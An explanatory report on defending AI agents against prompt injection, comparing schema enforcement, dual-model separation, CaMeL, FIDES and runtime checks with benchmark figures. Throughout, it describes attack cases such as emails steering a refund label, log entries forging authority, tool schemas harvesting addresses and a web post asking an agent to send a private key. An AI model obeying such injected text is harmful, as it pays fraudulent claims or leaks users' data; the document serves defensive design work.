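1. Injected text can harm a program only by making the model produce output outside the developer's format.
2. Schema enforcement makes such output impossible.
3. Therefore the attack fails.

Snyk, a software security company, makes a version of this argument in its guide *Building Safer AI Agents with Structured Outputs*, claiming that injected instructions "fail because they don't fit the structure". The guide's example is a program that sorts customer feedback using a schema with a sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), a category and a confidence score. Snyk argues that, at worst, the model will classify the attack itself as negative spam.

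A provider's guarantee that output will match the schema doesn't cover refusals or replies that reach the length limit. The guarantee also requires constrained decoding, and Snyk warns that some frameworks only paste the schema into the prompt, where an attacker's text can override it.

Output that fits the schema can still do harm. An injection in an email can lead the model to answer "refund", which is one of the three labels, so the mask permits it and the shop pays the refund. Similarly, in Snyk's example, an injected sentence could get a complaint labeled as positive feedback. The category field in that example is a bigger gap because it accepts any string, including the system prompt, which Snyk expects the schema to keep from leaking. Snyk concedes that valid output can be wrong and advises developers to check the values. It treats wrong values as the model's mistakes, but an attacker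 can also cause them on purpose.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas and enums (fields that accept only values from a set list) because they remove free-form channels for smuggling instructions or data into later steps. But it adds that structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk.

Some attacks depend on breaking the format. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a paper on phishing detection, describes injections that make the model's output unreadable to the rest of the program without changing the model's judgement. If the shop's fraud filter fails open, such an attack gets a claim paid even though the model never classified it as honest. Schema enforcement prevents this except when the model refuses to answer, so the filter should still fail closed. Enforcement also removes a warning sign, because the defence in *Clouding the Mirror*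 treats a serious format violation as possible evidence of manipulation, and constrained decoding allows almost no violations.

### Fixed labels under attack

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often injections succeed when the output can take only a few forms. They had GPT-4o mini read security logs, which record network traffic and include text that an attacker can write. The model had to label each entry as benign, suspicious or malicious, summarize it, or recommend a response. In every test, 120 malicious entries carried text meant to make the model overlook the attack. The figures are success rates, averaged over four types of injection:

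| Task | Plain prompt | Log fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 21% | 8% | 12% |
| Summary | 38% | 31% | 16% |
| Recommended response | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| Average | 26.6% | 17.3% | 11.8% |

Fixed outputs helped most with summaries, where free text gives a model many ways to play down an attack, but they didn't help with labels. The most successful injection against labels was a false claim of authority, which worked on 68 percent of entries with a plain prompt, 15 percent with marked fields, and 33 percent with marked fields and fixed labels. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the narrow choice gave the forged authority more weight. The margin of error is 7 to 9 points, so the rise from 15 to 33 percent is probably real. However, they tested one older model and imposed the labels after generation instead of through a mask, so the numbers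 may not carry over to a current system. An attack on a current system can still succeed when the output contains no forbidden characters.

### The worst permitted value

A weaker claim survives: enforcement limits the harm from one decision to the worst value that the schema permits. If $V$ is the set of permitted outputs and $h(v)$ is the harm that follows when the program acts on $v$, the limit is

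$$H_{\max} = \max_{v \in V} h(v)$$

For the three-label support desk, $H_{\max}$ is the price of one order. If the shop ran whatever commands the model wrote, $H_{\max}$ would be everything those commands could reach. The limit applies to each decision, and a schema doesn't restrict the number of emails. If 500 emails each lead to a wrongful refund of 200 dollars, the shop loses 100,000 dollars even though every output is valid.

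*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) makes the weaker claim for agents that defend a company's network. A model investigates an alert and returns a report with typed fields. Ordinary code then checks that the report parses and that the requested action appears in the agent's manifest, a file listing what the agent may do. A prompt injection could still lead the model to a wrong conclusion, but the damage would be "bounded by the manifest". The paper's tests did not include injections, so the claim rests on the design.

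The most harmful permitted output in these tests was to do nothing. A usable schema has to permit it, since an agent that had to block something after every alert would cut off machines not involved in an attack. In 13 of 18 simulated attacks, the agent blocked the right connection, and the attacker infected one machine and took no files. In four others the model returned no valid report, and in one it returned a valid report that did not confirm an attack. In all five, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files. Rejecting a malformed report, which is the safe choice before a payment, had the same result here as doing nothing.

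### Counting an attacker's influence in bits

How much narrower a schema makes the path from an attacker to the program can be expressed in bits. *L3M* (2026), a design for running AI agents, gives the rule that a choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, whatever the model read before choosing. For the support desk that is

$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives a slightly larger limit, $\log_2(|D|+1)$, where $|D|$ is the number of permitted messages. If the added 1 stands for a rejected message, the shop's limit is 2 bits. That is arguably the better count, because the program also has to handle a fourth outcome, a refusal by the model.

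Ten three-way decisions in a row allow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths, or about 15.8 bits. Nobody will test all of these paths, but every step on them runs a branch that a programmer wrote and can inspect. A free string is another matter. A note of 250 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters of basic English text, can carry

$$250 \times \log_2 95 \approx 1{,}640 \text{ bits}$$

A free-text field can hold a database query, a web address or instructions to another model. Without an enforced maximum length, which Anthropic's strict mode doesn't offer, only the token limit on the reply restricts the field's length.

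The theory behind such counts predates language models. *Quantification of Integrity* (Clarkson and Schneider) defines contamination as the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, and suppression as the amount of information that outputs lose. An email that makes the model answer "refund" regardless of the facts completely suppresses the correct verdict, which held at most 1.58 bits.

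None of these measures includes the price of a refund. Compare three fields:

| Field | Bits, at most | Worst permitted result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny a transfer of 5 million dollars | 1 | The company loses 5 million dollars |
| Refund, escalate or close | 1.58 | The shop pays one wrong refund |
| One of 256 background colours for a receipt | 8 | A customer gets an ugly receipt |

A field that holds only a few bits can do more damage than a larger one. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland give a similar example about secrets, a program that compares a guess with a password and answers "ok" or "reject". The answer has a capacity of one bit, yet "ok" reveals the whole password. With a million equally likely passwords, a guess yields about 0.00002 bits on average, but a correct guess yields all 20 bits.

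Bits are still a sensible measure of how much text, including leaked text, can get through a channel. If an attacker can see the shop's labels, leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 81 three-way answers. *L3M* therefore limits the total bits across requests rather than the bits per request.

The definition in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) is more useful for assessing damage because it starts from what an attacker can cause. It compares runs by their trusted inputs, such as the user's task, and their effects, such as payments, messages and deletions. If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different effects, something else caused the difference, normally the attacker's content. Some of this influence is intended at a support desk, where a complaint is supposed to affect the verdict. The definition therefore compares the system with a reference system and accepts both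 runs if the reference could have produced the same effects, perhaps after reading different untrusted content. The shop's reference might be a system that refunds only the buyer of an order, up to the price paid. A wrongful refund of 50 dollars to the buyer of a 50-dollar kettle would then be acceptable, but a payment to a stranger would not, even if both took the same number of bits.

### Schemas that someone else wrote

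So far the shop's own developers have chosen the permitted values. But an agent that uses tools through MCP fetches each tool's schema from the server that offers it, so the schema's author decides what the model has to write.

A parcel-tracking tool may need only a tracking number, but its schema could also require the customer's home address and a summary of the conversation. Under strict enforcement, the model can't finish the call without filling in those fields. The tool's owner then receives the data through a valid call, with every component working as documented. OpenAI warns that a model may send an MCP server more data than the user expected, and recommends that users approve every operation on such tools, including read-only ones. Approval helps in this case only if the person is shown all the arguments and reads them.

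A schema's field descriptions go into the prompt, so a third-party schema is untrusted input to the model as well as a constraint on its output. Researchers have shown that schemas can steer models into producing harmful content.

The shop can treat a schema like third-party code. A developer reads it before the agent uses it, the program stores the approved copy, and any later change needs a new review. The developer can also write a narrower schema with only the tracking number. If the tool's server then rejects the calls, the shop at least learns that the service requires the address.

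### Flaws in the engines

An inference server has to compile a schema before enforcing it, and the compiler is another program that handles outside input. Advisories from 2025 and 2026 describe several ways a request could crash this software or exhaust its resources.

Two of the flaws were in caches that store compiled grammars for reuse. OSV's *CVE-2025-29770* (2025) concerns an on-disk cache in Outlines that was on by default and had no size limit. XGrammar kept a similar cache in memory. According to OSV's *GHSA-389x-67px-mjg3* (2025), many small requests, each with a different schema, could fill the machine's memory, and version 0.1.18 fixed this by adding a limit. OSV's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) reports that the flaw also affected vLLM, which uses XGrammar.

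Other flaws arose from the size or shape of a grammar. XGrammar 0.1.23 introduced an optimizer that was very slow on grammars of more than 100,000 characters, such as those with huge lists of permitted values. OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) lists version 0.1.24 as the fix. Deeply nested grammars could crash the library until version 0.1.32, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25048*.

vLLM also lets users supply a regular expression as the output format. It passed these patterns to XGrammar or Outlines without a time limit on compilation. An automaton built from a pattern with $n$ positions can need up to $2^n$ states, which is over a million for $n = 20$. The Outlines route rejected certain risky features but didn't check how complex a pattern was, so a single request could occupy a worker process indefinitely. OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) gives this a severity of 8.7, which is high, and lists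 vLLM 0.24.0 as the fixed version. That fix overlooked a third engine with the same fault, lm-format-enforcer. NVD's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) records the remaining flaw, which version 0.26.0 fixed, and OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) calls it a "missed sibling" of the earlier one.

All of these flaws slow or stop a server, and none of the advisories describes stolen data or altered output. A customer can't trigger them by email, because the shop's developers wrote the schema. The risk is to services that accept schemas from their users and to agents that load tools from strangers. But if the shop's fraud filter runs on a stalled server and fails open, the shop will pay every claim that arrives during the outage, including fraudulent ones.

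### The five classes of flaw again

Ma and colleagues sorted 41 published flaws by what the software did with the model's output. They did not test schemas as a defence, so the verdicts in this table rest on how each class works. Much depends on whether the schema contains a free string or only narrow types, such as numbers within a range and fixed lists:

| Class | Flaws | Strict schema with a free string | Strict schema with narrow types only |
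|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | No difference | Stopped, where the task can do without code |
| Generated queries | 7 | No difference | Reduced |
| Agent or tool actions | 7 | Slightly reduced | Reduced |
| Rendering | 4 | No difference | Stopped, where fixed messages are enough |
| Parsing or dispatch | 3 | Depends on the parser | Mostly stopped |

For **generated code**, Langroid's 2025 flaw is close to a direct test of schema enforcement. The harmful expression was in `dataframe_calc`, a named field of a structured query plan, and the program evaluated whatever that field contained. Even perfect enforcement would have allowed the same expression in that field. LangChain's calculator could have used a schema with two numbers and one of four operators, which would have left no code to run. Open-ended data analysis can't be reduced to such a schema, so it still needs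 a sandbox.

**Generated queries** can often be broken into parts. When OpenAI launched strict enforcement, one of its examples was a tool for looking up orders. The model picks the table, the columns to return and the comparison operators from fixed lists, but the column that each condition tests and the value it compares can be free text. The program therefore has to pass the values through placeholders and, because a placeholder can't stand for a column name, check the column names against its own list. With both safeguards, the model can't reach another table or write a command that deletes rows. But the list of conditions may be empty, which requests everybody's orders. None of the listed columns identifies the customer either, so the program has to use the login to add a condition that limits the results to that customer.

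Strict tool calls can't name a tool that doesn't exist or put text where a number belongs. This helps little if the attacker wants to use a tool the agent already has. Cline's issue-sorting workflow gave a model a shell, and a schema that requires a string accepts any shell command. Replacing the shell with a tool that applies one of ten labels to an issue would have limited the worst valid output to a wrong label.

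A JSON string can contain a web page script, so requiring a string field does not prevent unsafe rendering. The program can instead have the model choose among messages that staff wrote, but this makes the assistant much less flexible.

In the **parsing** class, vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder ran an argument as code only if it lacked a recognized type, so declaring a recognized type for every argument would have prevented this. But whoever writes the tool definitions chooses the types, and on a shared server that person may be the attacker.

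By this count, a schema with a free string would have made no difference to 31 of the 41 flaws. A developer can often turn on strict mode with one line of code, but developers' fixes for these flaws changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws in the same group of systems.

### What ordinary code can check

Even with these gaps, schema enforcement often reduces the risk. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues point out in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) that a number, a true/false value or an item from a vetted list can't contain an instruction, as long as lists of such values are too short to spell one out. They set aside valid but misleading data as a separate problem. Typed values make that problem easier to work on, because ordinary code can compare an amount with a limit but can't reliably decide whether a paragraph is safe.

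Because the shop checks the order's owner and the refund limit, an attacker whose injection succeeds gets only a refund for a kettle they bought, and keeps the kettle. The shop can also add up the day's automatic refunds and send any refund that would push the total above 2,000 dollars to staff, so even a successful attack through many accounts costs at most 2,000 dollars a day. If the model described its refunds only in prose, the program would have to extract the amounts from text the attacker influences before it could add them up.

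The protection also depends on which record the code uses to check the model's number. Comparing it with the original request can catch an accidental error, but gives no protection at the support desk, where the attacker can write any number in the request. The order database is a better reference because customers can't edit the payment amounts in it.

Barbieri and colleagues describe a check of this type for their network agents, in which every target an agent blocks must appear in the data it received. They applied the check only after the runs, and all 13 blocks passed. But an attacker can influence some of that data, and a target that appears in it isn't necessarily malicious. In one trial, the same outside address received both legitimate monitoring traffic and the attacker's traffic, on different ports, so a check on the address alone would have accepted a block on either.

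## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

The order database can cap a refund, but the customer's email still influences whether the shop pays at all. Several designs published since 2023 limit that influence. In some, the software fixes the sequence of actions before any model reads the email. In others, the email can change only values that ordinary code checks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the common principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The designs assume that an injection will sometimes succeed against the model that reads the email, so they restrict what that model's output can affect.

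### Deciding before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns. In the simplest, the action selector, a model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never receives the results. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. Both actions are harmless no matter who requests them. The three-label support desk has the same structure, but its requests come from strangers and `pay_back` can do harm. The shop could use the pattern safely if "refund" only opened a case for staff to review.

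In the plan-then-execute pattern, a model turns a trusted request into a fixed list of tool calls, which the software then carries out. If an employee writes "Tell this customer when order 1182 will arrive", the plan is to look up the order and send one email. The customer's message can't add a payment to the plan, but it may still affect the wording of the email if a model reads the message while writing the reply.

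A fixed list of tools can also be too permissive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make the assistant find a confidential file and move it to a public drive.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model call. Suppose the shop wants to know how many customers have reported cracked kettles. One call per email returns true or false, and ordinary code counts the answers. An email with an injection can change the count by one, but it can't affect the answers for the other emails.

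Context minimization is meant to handle requests that contain hostile instructions. The software converts a customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message before a model writes the reply. A customer who asks for a car quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount gets the ordinary quote, because the model that writes it never receives the instruction. The reply also can't address any other part of the message that the query left out.

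### Two models and a controller

The other two patterns grew out of a proposal by Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, an ordinary program that stores the text in variables. To summarize a complaint for staff, the privileged model might write:

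```
VAR1 = fetch_email(5120)
VAR2 = reader("Summarize this complaint", VAR1)
show_to_staff("Summary: ", VAR2)
```

The controller fetches the email, passes it to the quarantined model (here `reader`) and displays the summary. The privileged model sees only the names `VAR1` and `VAR2`. If the email contains an instruction to issue a refund, the quarantined model may repeat it in the summary, but neither model will call `pay_back` because of it. A person reading the summary could still be tricked into issuing the refund.

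Willison allowed one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the output is one of those categories and then pass it to the privileged model.

In the same post he called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated and assistants less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, including text the user has copied from an attacker's page.

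### A program written from the request alone

Separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. Suppose a member of staff asks the agent to tell a customer when and where their order will arrive. Only the customer's email contains the order number, so the privileged model has to write a program without knowing it:

```
email  = get_email(5120)
number = reader("Which order is this about?", email.text)
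order  = find_order(number)
send_email(to   = email.sender,
           body = order.date + ", " + order.address)
```

An injection can't add a payment to this program, but it can make the quarantined model return another customer's order number. The shop would then send that customer's address to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this problem. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python from the user's request alone, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the call, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

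In the example, only the buyer and the shop's staff may read the address on an order, and the same restriction applies to the email's body because it contains that address. The policy for `send_email` checks whether the recipient is a permitted reader. It allows the email if the sender is the buyer and denies the call if the order belongs to someone else. The check needs a reliable sender address, so the mail server has to authenticate it. Willison welcomed CaMeL as a fix for the flaw in his own design.

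CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, which can waste work. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off the network, and a program without an approval step might run a long analysis before failing. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a finite-state model and searches its paths for violations before any tool runs. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which writes a new program. The shop could use this to require a lookup of earlier refunds on every path to `pay_back`. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it rejects some safe programs.

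*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the choice of Python because features such as dynamic types and exceptions make it hard to prove where information flows. It suggests a small language designed for security instead.

### Labels that limit the next action

FIDES, a Microsoft design, chooses tool calls one at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a label to each piece of data, stating whether it is trusted and who may read it. A value made from two others is trusted only if both were. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both:

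$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

If Ana and the staff may read an order, and only the staff may read a supplier's price list, then only the staff may read a text based on both. A policy can therefore stop the agent from sending that text to Ana.

The planning model's context also has a label. In an ordinary agent, a single untrusted email would make the whole context untrusted, and a policy that permits payments only from a trusted context would then block every payment. To avoid this, FIDES puts untrusted fields in variables and leaves trusted ones visible. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool, ask an isolated model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the context untrusted, and the restrictions then apply.

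For the support email, the planning model could send a query about whether the customer reports a broken item and require a boolean (true or false) answer. Constrained decoding enforces the type, and the label records it. A policy can then accept an untrusted boolean where it would reject an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues use this for an assistant that checks emails for meeting requests. If a first query returns true, a second extracts the details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The only action the email can trigger is creating an appointment, but the email also supplies the date and the list of participants.

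The labels track data that moves from one place to another, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent emails a supplier only when a customer's order is large, the supplier learns something about the order just by receiving the email. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions.

### Numbers and fixed choices between the models

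Jacob and colleagues built three agents around such restricted channels. The quarantined model in each can send the privileged one only integers, decimal numbers, booleans and items from a fixed list. They compared each agent with an undefended version:

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
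| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent has to judge products partly by customer reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined model reduces each review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. A median limits the effect of a single bad value. If five reviews have support scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the median is 3. An injection that turns the 2 into a 10 would raise the median to 4 and the mean from 4.2 to 5.8. An attacker who can post many reviews can still control the median.

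The calendar agent reduces an email thread to a list of one-hour slots, which contains nearly everything it needs to propose a time.

Bug reports are harder to reduce. The quarantined model turns each report into a bug category, an estimate of the fix's scope, and a list of suspicious places in the code, given by file and line number. A planning model with a clean copy of the code proposes three fixes. A judge that has read the report compares them and returns only the number of the best one, and a final agent then writes that fix in another clean copy. This system fixed about a third fewer bugs than the undefended version. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the explanations in real bug reports, which the permitted types can't convey. They also had to do considerable testing to find a workable schema.

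A support desk resembles the calendar more than the bug tracker. The reading model could return an order number, one of five kinds of complaint and a boolean for whether the customer attached a photo. The privileged model would not see the customer's tone or any unusual circumstances, so the list of complaints needs an "other" value that sends the email to staff.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies similar restrictions to agents that use websites. It also permits dates, and it requires a minimum and a maximum for every number so that an attacker can't hide a long message in its digits. When a question needs a text answer, such as the full name of a contributor to a software project, the user sees the question, the untrusted content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer.

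In *L3M*, a program fetches a public bug report and gives it to a fresh model that has no project files or network access. The model returns one word from a menu, and the system then discards the model. The report can therefore influence only which word the model returns, provided the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more. The design gives no protection if the main agent opens the report itself.

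### What separation costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, measures both usefulness and security. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 tasks that a user might request and 36 attacker goals, such as making an unauthorized payment. The attacks arrive in data that the agent reads, such as emails, files and web pages. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. Task completion is for runs without an attack, and the last column counts the attacks that succeeded after the researchers reviewed the benchmark's verdicts:

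| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Labels and policies, no variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Average task completion across the four environments fell from 84 percent to 42 percent with labels and policies alone, and to 50 percent with FIDES. When the researchers switched off the policies, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planning model could open a variable and continue. A simpler defence, in which a model selects the necessary tools at the start and the software disables the rest, let 20 attacks through.

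The zeros depend partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A shop has no such list and has to decide for itself which fields outsiders can write to. The review also excluded attacks that only changed text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. A false sentence in a reply could still cost a shop money if it sends the agent's text to customers.

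The version of FIDES in this test did not use constrained decoding for its queries, so the results don't measure the boolean channel. The best evidence for restricted types still comes from the three agents of Jacob and colleagues.

Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, mainly because o1 handled variables more reliably. With policies switched off, FIDES was only 6.3 percent behind an ordinary agent that also used o1.

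Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite losses of up to 30 percent on AgentDojo for designs such as CaMeL and FIDES. But they object to the usual comparison, in which the defended agent must finish without help while the undefended one may do anything. Real products often ask a person first. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, reads files on its own but requests approval for other tool calls. The researchers therefore counted approvals, requiring one for every consequential action by the basic agent, and one for each policy violation by the others. These are the results for o3-mini:

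| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and policies, no variables | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia tells the planning model which policies apply, so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. By this measure, separation makes the agent more useful if the organization would otherwise require approvals. An organization that lets its agent act without approvals will notice only the tasks that separation prevents the agent from completing.

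There is less evidence on token use. Each question to an isolated model adds a call, which increases delay and token use, and Costa and colleagues had not optimized FIDES for efficiency. On WASP, a benchmark of web agents, Prudentia needed about as many rounds as the basic agent (an average of 5.6 to 8.5, compared with 5.5 to 8.6). It blocked every attack and needed no approvals. However, the WASP tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the planning model can do both without reading what strangers wrote. A support desk that has to question an isolated model about every email would use more tokens.

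AgentDojo has also become easier for undefended agents. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reran its attacks on five newer models. None succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at most 3.1 percent succeeded against the others. These are fixed attacks that the model developers may have trained against, so the result is weak evidence about how the models would handle an attacker who adapts. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time, and bypassed 12 other defences with similar ease. The main advantage of separation over better training is that it doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks.

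### When the next step depends on the email

A fixed plan works for "Tell this customer when the order will arrive", but not for "Do what this email asks". Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions works for everything the data might contain. Such tasks make up 5 percent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10 percent of its travel tasks, but 43 to 44 percent of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy cannot distinguish from an injection.

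CaMeL programs can contain branches, so a program can handle a broken item differently from a late parcel. But the privileged model has to write every branch before the program reads the email, and it can't revise the program afterwards. According to *Twin Agent* (2026), planning first is less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent repeatedly examines results and changes its strategy.

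One design gives the reading model a list of whole tasks to choose from. For example, FIDES can have it choose among scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email and sending an out-of-office reply, and the planning model continues from that choice. This design has the same weakness as the support desk's three labels, but the shop can require approval for tasks that cost money.

Another design, Prudentia, lets the user vouch for data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a ten-item to-do list. If the user endorses the email before the planning model opens it, the context remains trusted and the agent can complete all ten items. Otherwise, the user has to approve each of the ten actions separately. Endorsing the email is more convenient, but it covers everything in the email, including any instruction the user overlooked, so it is better suited to messages from senders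 the user trusts.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss because they think a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for specific applications, with clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted data. For the shop, this means automating the common requests and leaving requests such as "do what this email asks" to staff.

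Even where a fixed plan works, a customer can still falsely claim that a kettle is cracked, and a separated system will pass on the boolean "true". Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy can require trusted arguments as well as a trusted choice of action, which would keep an email from supplying the account number for a refund. It wouldn't help with the kettle claim, because the customer is the only source.

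### Checks at the moment of action

A final set of controls applies just before the agent acts, whichever design produced the tool call. ClawGuard, from April 2026, is an example for agents whose tool calls cannot be planned in advance. Before the agent uses any tool, a model derives rules from the user's request alone, and the user reviews them. The rules list the permitted and forbidden tools, file locations and network addresses. The operator adds basic rules that no task can override, such as a ban on reading stored passwords.

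The software then compares every tool call with the rules. It blocks a call that matches a forbidden entry, even if the call also matches a permitted one. If everything in the call is on the permitted list, the call runs. Otherwise the user decides, and the software blocks the call if the user doesn't answer. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of three blog posts, one of which contains an instruction to send a private key to an outside server. The software blocks the resulting call because the task doesn't permit shell commands and, independently, because the basic rules protect the key file.

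ClawGuard's hardest tests put the malicious text in tool descriptions, tool responses and skill files, which are instructions that extend what an agent can do. Averaged over the five models, these are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Benchmark | Undefended | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SkillInject (skill files) | 34% | 8% |
| MCPTox (MCP tools) | 38% | 11% |
| MCPSecurityBench (MCP tools) | 23% | 5% |

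The tests automatically refused every call that needed a person's decision, so the results don't include attacks that would succeed because a hurried user approved them. Zhao and colleagues report that ClawGuard did not make agents less useful or add a significant number of tokens. Its rules restrict tools and their targets, so an attack that uses a permitted tool on a permitted target can still pass. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes a similar gap in network restrictions. If an agent may send email, an injection can make it put confidential data in a plausible message. Stopping that requires a record of where the data came from.

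The support desk should therefore limit the arguments each permitted tool accepts, as the refund checks against the order database do. These limits must apply to the same parsed call that the executor runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also advise giving an agent no more access than its user has, and replacing broad tools with narrow ones. For example, a standard file-search command can also run programs on the files it finds, so an agent should get a search tool without that option.

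Confirmation by a person is the most flexible check, but also the one most easily weakened by overuse. Willison expects users who see many requests to click "OK" as fast as possible. Even an attentive user may miss data that an attacker has encoded in invisible characters. Approval works better when ordinary code decides which calls need it, because injected text then can't make the model skip the request. The request should show the exact recipient and amount, and where each came from. If the shop receives 1,000 refund claims a day and asks staff to confirm only the 30 above 200 dollars, staff have time to open each of those 30 orders.

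The shop can also make actions reversible. The agent could save replies as drafts and hold refunds in a queue for 24 hours, during which staff can cancel them. Staff could then spot a sudden run of similar claims before the shop pays them. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their refunds, and the delay helps only if someone checks the queue. Making actions reversible also can't protect information, because nobody can take back a customer's address once the agent has sent it to a stranger.
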